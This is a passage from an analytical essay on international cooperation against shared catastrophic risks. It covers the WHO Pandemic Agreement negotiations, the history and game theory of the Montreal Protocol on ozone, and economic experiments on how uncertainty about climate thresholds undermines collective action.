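A government can also neglect surveillance for years without anyone noticing. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, a government that cuts its programme for a four-year term has a 92% chance of finishing the term before one starts. Cohen found that even during the smallpox campaign, donors lost interest as the number of cases fell.

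WHO's budget is under the same pressure. In May 2025 its members approved $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down from the $5.3 billion proposed in February, but they agreed to raise their membership fees by 20%, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025).

### The Pandemic Agreement

The same assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May, after more than three years of negotiation that began in response to COVID-19. Slovakia had insisted on a committee vote the day before, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement*. The result was 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands among those that abstained. About sixty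 other members did not vote.

The United States took no part in the final talks. President Trump had announced in January 2025 that the country would leave WHO, and BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reported that the agreement would not bind the United States. American companies could still choose to take part, but in an emergency the US government could keep their vaccines in the country without breaking the agreement.

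Article 12 of the text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), sets out the central bargain. Countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, each participating manufacturer signs a binding contract to give WHO rapid access, in a pandemic emergency, to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO distributes the products according to health risk and need.

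Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes the fixed share of production as one of developing countries' key demands. The last dispute was over technology transfer, which some governments wanted to be purely voluntary. In the final text, transfer is "as mutually agreed", so no company has to share its methods unless it agrees to.

Most of the other obligations are mild. Governments "should avoid" excessive national stockpiles and must "consider" setting aside some of their purchases for countries in need. A committee will help governments comply, but it cannot punish them, and its recommendations are not binding. After two years, members may withdraw with a year's notice. This puts the agreement at step four of the five, binding limits with little enforcement.

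Article 22 of the agreement denies WHO the power to impose lockdowns, which many critics had feared during the negotiations. It also denies WHO any power to make a country "ban or accept travellers", though this has had less attention. WHO therefore cannot stop governments from imposing travel bans on a country that reports an outbreak, as they did with South Africa. Fear of such bans is the main reason for hiding an outbreak, and the agreement does little to reduce it. The sample bargain might help indirectly, by giving a country that finds a new pathogen something in return for sharing it.

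### Samples in return for vaccines

The agreement is not in force. Governments left the details of the bargain to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which a working group has been negotiating since July 2025. No country can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex.

The exchange is difficult partly because the two sides deliver at different times. A country with an outbreak hands over samples in the first week, but the vaccines come months later, when every government wants them for its own citizens. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia doubted it could afford. Governments settled that dispute in 2011 with a separate framework for influenza, under which countries already provide samples in return for a share of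 vaccines. Such an exchange is therefore possible, although no influenza pandemic has yet tested the framework.

Poorer countries want manufacturers to commit to terms before they can use samples and data. During COVID-19, many of these countries shared samples promptly but were among the last to get vaccines. The Africa Group has proposed a "federated" system, in which samples and data stay with national or regional centres and a manufacturer must sign a contract with WHO and accept terms of access before using them. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Guyana's delegate argued countries should not have to improvise deals during a pandemic, and that Indonesia's saw nothing unusual in wanting to know what each side has promised. Pakistan answered the objection that companies can find sequences elsewhere by saying that this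 isn't the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Its delegate said that "countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Many drug-producing countries give priority to speed and to keeping manufacturers in the system. The European Union has proposed a "hybrid" system with several routes to access and open databases. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the other side's "transactional approach" unsuited to getting good results and complained that an ideological dispute over the annex was holding up the whole agreement. Open data let any scientist start work at once, as they did in January 2020, whereas a contract dispute in the first weeks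 of an outbreak could lead to deaths everywhere. Manufacturers also have to agree to take part, and they may decide that access isn't worth the terms developing countries propose, which include subscription fees, compulsory technology transfer and licences for other producers. The agreement's text supports part of this case, since it calls for open access to data and faster research, alongside traceability.

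Each side has identified a real risk. Suppose the world makes 10 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic. If companies responsible for 60% of production take part and each provides 20% of its doses, WHO gets 1.2 billion. If tougher terms raise each company's share to 30% but reduce participation to 30% of production, WHO gets only 0.9 billion. If the terms are vague enough for every company to join but only half of the promised 20% arrives, it gets 1 billion. Nobody knows which case is most realistic.

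The two positions are closer than the speeches suggest. Cullinan reports that the European Union opposes standard contracts, but Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that both models include legally binding ones. More than 80 developing countries want to write complete standard contracts into the annex. Under the other model, the annex would set minimum terms and WHO would negotiate the details with each company. The two models also differ on who holds the data and when a company's obligations begin.

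Even a perfect contract would bind only the manufacturer, and the government of the country where the factory stands could still block exports. The agreement only recognises that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. India's export restrictions in 2021 could probably have met these criteria.

On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the working group another year. The seventh round of talks, in July, ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). After the September round, Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) described some convergence but no consensus, even on which pathogens the system should cover. The ninth round ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished. Governments now aim to have it ready for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's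 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

If they succeed, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. In September, an Ebola epidemic that Cullinan calls the world's fastest was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If a new pandemic begins before the agreement takes effect, poorer countries would again have no general guarantee of vaccines in return for their samples.

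## Ozone: when self-interest and treaty design pointed the same way

The ozone layer, between about 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, drift up to it and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone is a joint-effort problem because some CFCs last for a century or more and a tonne does the same damage whichever country releases it.

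Unlike the Pandemic Agreement, the Montreal Protocol on ozone is in force, and every country has joined it. The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which serves the protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The United States cut its emissions largely because doing so was in its interest even without the treaty, while for many of the countries that joined later, the treaty itself made cuts in their interest.

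### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1971 scientists suggested that losing 1% of the ozone would cause another 7,000 cases of skin cancer a year. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone, although nobody had yet observed any loss. American consumers soon cut their demand for spray cans by more than half, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. In 1978 it banned CFCs in all but essential spray cans, at little cost, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

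The European Community refused to follow. Its governments adopted voluntary codes instead, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting them, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. European companies warned that regulation would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and most governments thought the benefits were too speculative to justify those losses.

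American resolve weakened as well. In 1982, under Reagan, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned CFC spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The next year the US government changed course and asked the rest of the world to adopt the same ban. The Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost them little because their factories had spare capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done or could easily do, and the talks stayed deadlocked through 1984.

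In 1985 American officials began to stress a new theory that ozone concentrations might suddenly collapse. Like Reagan in his remark to Gorbachev that year, they appealed to a disaster that would hurt everybody. European leaders called it "scare-mongering". That March, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no limits.

Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. The "hole" grew to the size of the United States. James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, who studied British policy on ozone, wrote that the discovery transformed the politics of the negotiations as well as the science. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought it had less effect on the negotiations, because nobody had yet shown that CFCs were the cause.

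The timing partly supports Benedick. The United States had backed international controls since 1983, before anyone knew of the hole. But Europe had resisted for a decade and gave way within two years of the discovery, though a major 1986 review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had also strengthened the case for controls. The hole probably made delay harder to defend in public, and it had a clearer effect on the later tightening of controls. In March 1988 a panel set up by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. By 1990 governments that had earlier agreed to halve their CFC use had agreed to end it.

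More than sixty countries, over half of them developing, met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998 and a freeze on halons from 1992. Halons are used in fire extinguishers and also destroy ozone.

### What the United States expected to gain

Reagan's officials had argued about ozone among themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted strict limits and the budget office did not. According to Benedick, a study by the president's economic advisers helped to settle the matter by finding that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's own estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

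| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost, and the benefits of the treaty about 170 times.

These estimates are very uncertain. The EPA expected the treaty to prevent more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. A 1997 Canadian study estimated that it would prevent 333,500 worldwide, but counted only those up to 2060. Most of the American benefits therefore lay far in the future, and they look large partly because officials chose a low discount rate, which gave those distant benefits nearly as much weight as present ones. Still, acting alone would have been a mistake for the United States only if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of 65.

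The same analysis shows why the United States wanted a treaty anyway. The EPA expected 15.7% of the ozone layer to be gone by 2050 with no controls, 10.4% with American cuts alone, and 1.9% with the treaty. American cuts alone would have delayed the damage by some decades, but by 2100 growth in other countries' emissions would have brought the loss to 49%, compared with 50% with no controls and 1.2% under the treaty.

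The table has no row for free riding, in which every other country makes the cuts and the United States does not. But the $21 billion cost is only 0.6% of the treaty's benefits, so taking part was better than free riding if American participation accounted for more than that share of the benefits. It almost certainly did, because the United States used so much CFC.

Sunstein concludes that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The country stood to gain from its own cuts even if no one else made any, which Keohane would call harmony, and it needed cooperation only to get other countries to make cuts. Many of those countries expected to gain less. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so countries where most people have dark skin had a weaker reason to act.

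### Why Kyoto went the other way

Sunstein argues that the United States followed the same reasoning when it led on ozone and when it refused to join the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. On some of the most influential estimates, the United States would have lost by complying with Kyoto, whether it complied alone or along with every other party.

The two largest emitters, the United States and China, had little to gain from limiting warming. In the estimates Sunstein used, the damage from 2.5°C of warming was 0.45% of national income for the United States, 0.22% for China, 2.83% for rich European countries and 4.93% for India. Russia was expected to benefit slightly. Britain, which had resisted limits on CFCs, became one of the strongest supporters of limits on greenhouse gases. Sunstein sees this as evidence that governments were following their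 interests, since a general commitment to the environment would not explain why Britain and the United States switched positions.

Daniel Magraw disputes this in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*. A US government official from 1992 to 2001, he recalls no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis that did much to shape American policy on Kyoto. He blames hostility to regulation and international law, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that had almost stopped approving environmental treaties. When one of his staff asked President George W. Bush why he would not sign, Bush reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool". Magraw also considers the estimates too speculative to be useful, because climate uncertainties are so large and many of the losses, such as damage to cultures or ecosystems, have no meaningful price.

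Magraw is probably right that officials did not decide by consulting a table, but several of the reasons he gives are themselves costs. Oil and coal companies would lobby against a treaty that threatened them even if no economist had estimated the total national cost. With ozone, the largest American CFC producer had changed sides before the talks ended. Sunstein's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about which interests had influence than about formal analysis.

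Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but they find a problem with Sunstein's suggested remedy, a global carbon tax or a global market in emission permits that would include China. If China received enough permits to cover its expected growth, the United States would get fewer and have to buy some back. On Sunstein's own figures, that would make the deal worse for the United States, the country he wanted to attract.

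Their other criticism is that the damage estimates treat a small chance of an enormous loss as a small, certain one. For example, a 2% chance of losing 25% of national income counts as a certain loss of 0.5%. People routinely pay more than the average loss to insure their houses against fire, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could think of emission cuts in the same way. The American interest in a climate treaty might then look much larger. This weakens Sunstein's comparison, though it could change what governments do only if they adopted that view.

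### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, resisted strict regulation for years. In the 1970s one of its senior executives told the Senate that the link between chlorine and ozone was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company endorsed an international limit on CFCs. Historians give several reasons for the change, and Sunstein thinks the question remains open.

Sunstein, citing Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), links DuPont's change of position to progress in developing safe substitutes for CFCs. But DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and in 1986 it said it would need about five more years, so the European Community went too far in suspecting that American companies had already developed them in secret. The substitutes would also cost more than CFCs, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs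 were legal, so DuPont could sell them in quantity only if governments restricted CFCs.

DuPont could also expect to profit from a treaty. American producers believed they could beat foreign rivals in the market for new chemicals. They also had less to lose than European producers, which still had their spray-can business, because the 1978 ban had already ended the American one. DuPont warned that participation had to be as broad as possible, or CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. This warning suggests that DuPont cared about more than its image. Image probably mattered as well, since CFCs were not especially profitable and defending them could hurt the company's other businesses.

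The best evidence for the influence of science comes from 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March the NASA panel published its findings, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Neither its profit prospects nor its image can have changed enough in three weeks to explain the reversal.

The evidence suggests that DuPont wanted the limit to be international because of profit, and that scientific findings explain much of the timing. DuPont could also accept those findings more easily because it had something else to sell. ICI later changed its position too. Maxwell and Weiner write that it had come to see commercial opportunities in substitutes, and the European Community, which had once resisted even an aerosol ban, was by then pressing for a complete phase-out.

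### Cuts before the treaty required them

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than the protocol required before its limits took effect. They argued that the treaty largely recorded what these countries were already willing to do. Downs and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which compliance is high because a treaty requires little.

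The finding has two weaknesses as evidence against the treaty. First, Sunstein points out that countries may have cut early because they saw the limits coming. A company that expected its sales to halve by 1998 would not have built a new CFC factory in 1988. Second, the early cuts are weak evidence about the harder task that followed, which was to eliminate CFCs entirely and to stop their use from growing in countries such as China and India. Murdoch and Sandler's result is good evidence that many governments had their own reasons to begin cutting, but it does not show that they would have eliminated CFCs, or that other countries would have joined them, without the treaty.

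### How a trade ban changes the game

The protocol required its members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), Barrett argues that these trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

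Suppose ten countries trade CFCs and the goods that contain them. Trade with each partner is worth 1 to a country, so trade with all nine others is worth 9. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 and gives each of the ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. The table shows what one country gets, depending on how many of the others have joined the treaty. Under the trade ban, members and outsiders can't trade with each other.

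| Others that have joined | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

Without the ban, a country is always better off by 3 if it stays out, so all ten stay out and get 9 each, although each would get 15 if all joined. With the ban, every country that joins still gives an outsider 1 by protecting the ozone layer but also takes away 1 in trade, so an outsider gets 9 however many others have joined. If *m* others have joined, a country that joins gets 2*m* − 3, which is more than 9 once *m* is above 6. Both "everyone in" and "everyone out" are now stable.

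The ban is dangerous for its members when few countries take part. In the example, if only three joined, each would get 1, down from 9 before the treaty. To avoid this, the protocol's drafters delayed its start until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a treaty that starts only when eight countries have ratified removes the risk, because nothing changes for the first seven until the eighth joins, and then each member gets 11.

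Members also lose trade when they impose a ban, so outsiders may doubt that they will do it. In this case, members had a selfish reason to impose a ban, because without one, CFC factories could move abroad and sell their products back, which would take business from the members' own industries and leave the ozone layer no safer. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and the threat to those exports was probably an important reason. Nearly every country eventually joined, so members seldom had to impose the ban.

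The example also helps with the disagreement between Barrett, who credits the trade sanctions, and Anomaly, who credits cheap substitutes. If phasing out CFCs costs *c*, the last country to join under the trade ban gets 19 − *c* by joining and 9 by staying out, so it gains by joining only when *c* is below 10. Without the ban, it gains only when *c* is below 1. Cheap substitutes and trade sanctions therefore worked together. Substitutes had to keep the cost below 10 for the ban to work, but at any cost between 1 and 10 they would not have been enough without it.

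The same reasoning suggests why a similar ban would have been much harder to add to Kyoto. Manufacturers use fossil fuels to make almost everything, so a ban on goods made with them would stop most trade with non-members. Outsiders would have more to lose, but members would lose just as much trade, and fewer governments would believe that members would enforce the ban.

### Payments, delays and tighter limits

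China and India objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. China and India used few CFCs, but their use was growing, and they wanted refrigerators. The protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a limit for ten years and gave them another ten to halve it, but this delay was not enough for either China or India.

In 1990 governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They promised $240 million for the first three years if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992.

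Suppose the tenth country in the example would have to pay 12 to phase out CFCs, three times as much as the others. With the other nine already in and the ban in force, it gets 7 by joining and 9 by staying out, so the others must pay it at least 2 to join. Without the ban, staying out would be worth 18, and they would have to pay at least 11. The ban makes side payments much cheaper because a country that stays out loses its trade with the members. The nine can easily afford 2, since each gains 1 from the tenth country's phase-out and 1 from renewed trade.

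Fairness also played a part. Without the fund, a trade ban would have punished poor countries for a problem that rich ones had caused. China and India might have stayed out together and traded with each other, which is what makes a ban fail in the example.

A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer. In London, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and two years later rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The protocol made tightening the limits fairly easy because a two-thirds majority can do it for any chemical already covered, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

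The modest start was useful because it brought countries into a treaty they could strengthen later. Better evidence and cheaper substitutes then made stricter limits acceptable. This partly answers Downs and colleagues, since a treaty that requires little at first can eventually require a great deal.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Members report their own production and use of CFCs, and the protocol sends no inspectors into factories. Scientists can check the reported totals by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In the early 2010s the atmosphere held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, and about 2% of this, or 110,000 tonnes, broke down each year. If old foam and refrigerators leaked 55,000 tonnes a year, the total should have fallen by 55,000 tonnes a year. A fall of only 40,000 would mean somebody was releasing an extra 15,000.

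In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. By then every country should have stopped making CFC-11 for uses the treaty banned, and reported production was close to zero.

Global totals cannot show where a gas comes from. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of the wind. Air that had passed over eastern China carried more CFC-11 than before. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, some 40% to 60% of the global increase, to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 Chinese companies that admitted making foam with CFC-11, which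 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Chinese officials at first doubted that illegal foam could explain so much. But they inspected factories around the country, closed illegal producers and began building their own monitoring network. In 2021 Montzka, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues reported in two papers that emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply and that global emissions in 2019 had returned to about their level before the rise. The damage to the ozone layer was probably small because emissions fell so soon.

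The members achieved this without trade sanctions. The treaty's trade ban is aimed at countries outside it, and China was a member that had received money from the fund. Publicity was enough, probably because the government had little to gain from protecting small companies that broke its own laws. It would have been harder to embarrass a government that had ordered the production itself.

Detection was slower than this success suggests. Scientists took about six years to notice the emissions and another year to locate some of them. They never found the source of much of the remaining increase because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

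### A slow recovery and fewer stations

If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the 2022 international scientific assessment. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

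The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

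A larger concern is that the protocol's limits exempt ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the drafters assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their finding that the share is now about 3.6% and that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, most likely 7.

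Governments discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Ending the exemption would cost more than banning CFC spray cans did, because the chemical industry depends on feedstocks to make many other products. The protocol has been less successful with feedstocks, which have no cheap replacement, as one would expect from Anomaly's argument.

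Money is also short. Experts advising the members estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but it is at most 57% of what the experts recommended. Most of the remaining work in developing countries concerns HFCs, which threaten the climate more than the ozone layer, so rich countries may be less willing to pay for it.

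WMO warned in September that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Monitoring is a public good too, so each government can leave it to the others. It can also embarrass a country by revealing its emissions. IISD describes the mismatch between what countries report and what scientists measure as one of the more contentious subjects of the 2025 meeting.

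At the Kigali meeting, governments discussed the same mismatch for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also discussed building stations in regions that have few of them, particularly in the global South. They acknowledged that the gaps mattered but could not agree on how the host countries would operate the stations, so they made no decision. A factory in one of those regions could release CFCs for years before anyone found the source.

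## When fear of a catastrophe is enough, and when it is not

Members of the Montreal Protocol could threaten to restrict trade with outsiders. Climate agreements have had no comparable threat, so their supporters have relied largely on the danger itself to motivate countries. Climate, like ozone, is a joint-effort problem. If each tonne of carbon dioxide only makes the damage slightly worse, every country gains by leaving the cuts to others. But if catastrophe begins at a threshold, Barrett's 2013 model implies that countries can agree to stay below it without punishing anyone, as long as they know where it is and staying below it costs much less than crossing it. Researchers have tested this in games that volunteers play for money.

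### Paying to avoid a loss

*Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential early experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they each put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, without talking to one another. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

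A player who paid the fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. The table compares this with the expected payoff for a player who paid nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing everything | Fair share, group succeeds | Pay nothing, group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 50% |

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that people must see a high risk before they will act together, and that even a high risk may not be enough. But the 10% version is weak evidence of a failure to cooperate, because those players did better by letting the group fail. It is harder to explain why half the groups in the 90% version missed the target, since success was worth €16 to each player.

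Barrett blames the failure on the rule against communication, and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If all six players joined, each would keep €20. If one refused, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them, keeping €23.20 each, and leave the outsider to pay the missing €36. The outsider would then have €4 left, no more than it could expect if it risked the catastrophe, so nobody would gain by leaving the treaty. The danger of catastrophe deters holdouts, as the trade ban did in the ozone treaty.

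Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues let some groups make non-binding pledges in a 2011 version of the game with a 50% risk. The computer collected €36 of the €120 target in the first three rounds, which made it worthwhile for players to contribute the rest. Pledges raised the success rate from 50% to 70% when the players had equal funds. When the computer had taken all €36 from three of the six players, pledges raised the rate from 20% to 60%, because richer players could signal early that they would make up the difference.

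### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Governments can talk freely, but they don't know where the climate's thresholds lie. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of this uncertainty on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, like the small benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

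A fair share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6 in total. If the other nine students bought their shares, a student who bought nothing saved €6 but lost €15, plus another €0.75 because the group had 15 fewer chips, so buying was clearly better. If the others bought nothing, one student could not reach 150 chips even by buying all 20 of theirs, so buying none was better. This is a coordination game, and the pledges gave the students a way to choose the good outcome.

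In another version, a computer chose the threshold after everyone had paid, with every value from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. This uncertainty turned the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once the group had 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to its buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip returned €0.20 to the student who had paid €1 for it. But it was worth €2 to the whole group, and if everybody had bought all 20 chips, each student would have ended up €14 better off than if nobody had bought any.

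Barrett and Dannenberg also tried versions in which the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. Each version had ten groups, and the table shows the average number of chips per group.

| What was uncertain | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | Catastrophe certain for 9 of 10 |
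| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | Catastrophe certain for 7 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. When they did not know it, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. This is unsurprising because even the smallest possible loss was well above the €6 cost of a fair share.

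Students who did not know the threshold pledged more than those who did, but then bought only about half of what they had pledged. Many told the researchers that they had used their proposals to motivate others. Among students who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as much as they had pledged.

Both groups that failed with a known threshold did so because one student bought far less than promised. When a group aims for exactly 150 chips, it needs every member's share, so a joint-effort problem becomes much like a weakest-link problem.

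### How much uncertainty is too much

The same reasoning shows how precisely the parties must know the threshold. Let it lie anywhere within a range of *R* chips. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. If *X* is the loss, this is worth *X*/*R* to the buyer, who also receives the ordinary benefit *b*. If an expensive chip costs *c*, it is worth buying when

*X*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or *R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

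With the experiment's values, the dividing line is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Groups should be able to cooperate below that line if each member expects the others to, but free riding should prevail above it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five versions of the game, again with ten groups each.

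| Threshold | Range in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 (one group had a 7% chance) | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the formula predicted. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows. The result is still impressive because the theory could easily have failed such a precise test.

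Although uncertainty about the loss was found not to matter, the formula shows that the average size of the loss matters a great deal. For cooperation to survive a range of 100 chips, either the loss would have to be €95, more than six times as large, or an expensive chip would have to cost €0.20 instead of €1. Cheaper technology can therefore make up for poor knowledge of the threshold, and it may be easier to obtain than better knowledge. Governments cooperated on ozone without knowing of any exact threshold, partly because substitutes for CFCs were cheap. With advanced AI, too, nobody knows exactly how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

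The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst climate outcomes might be so terrible that almost any expense would be justified to make them less likely, even if their probability is already small. The loss, *X*, would then be practically unlimited, and cooperation could survive almost any amount of uncertainty. Barrett replies that on those assumptions every country should put its economy on a war footing against climate change, whether or not others joined in. No country has done so, which suggests that governments either don't believe the possible loss is unlimited or don't act on that belief.

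### Warnings that arrive late

Scientists might be able to reduce the uncertainty as a threshold approaches, because an ice sheet or ocean current close to its tipping point may recover more slowly from small disturbances, which they could measure. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning would help a group avoid catastrophe if it had started out uncertain about the threshold. In groups of six, 240 volunteers at an Australian university played a ten-round game like Milinski's, but with pledges. The groups had to raise either a known $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that the amount was between $84 and $156, or between $108 and $132.

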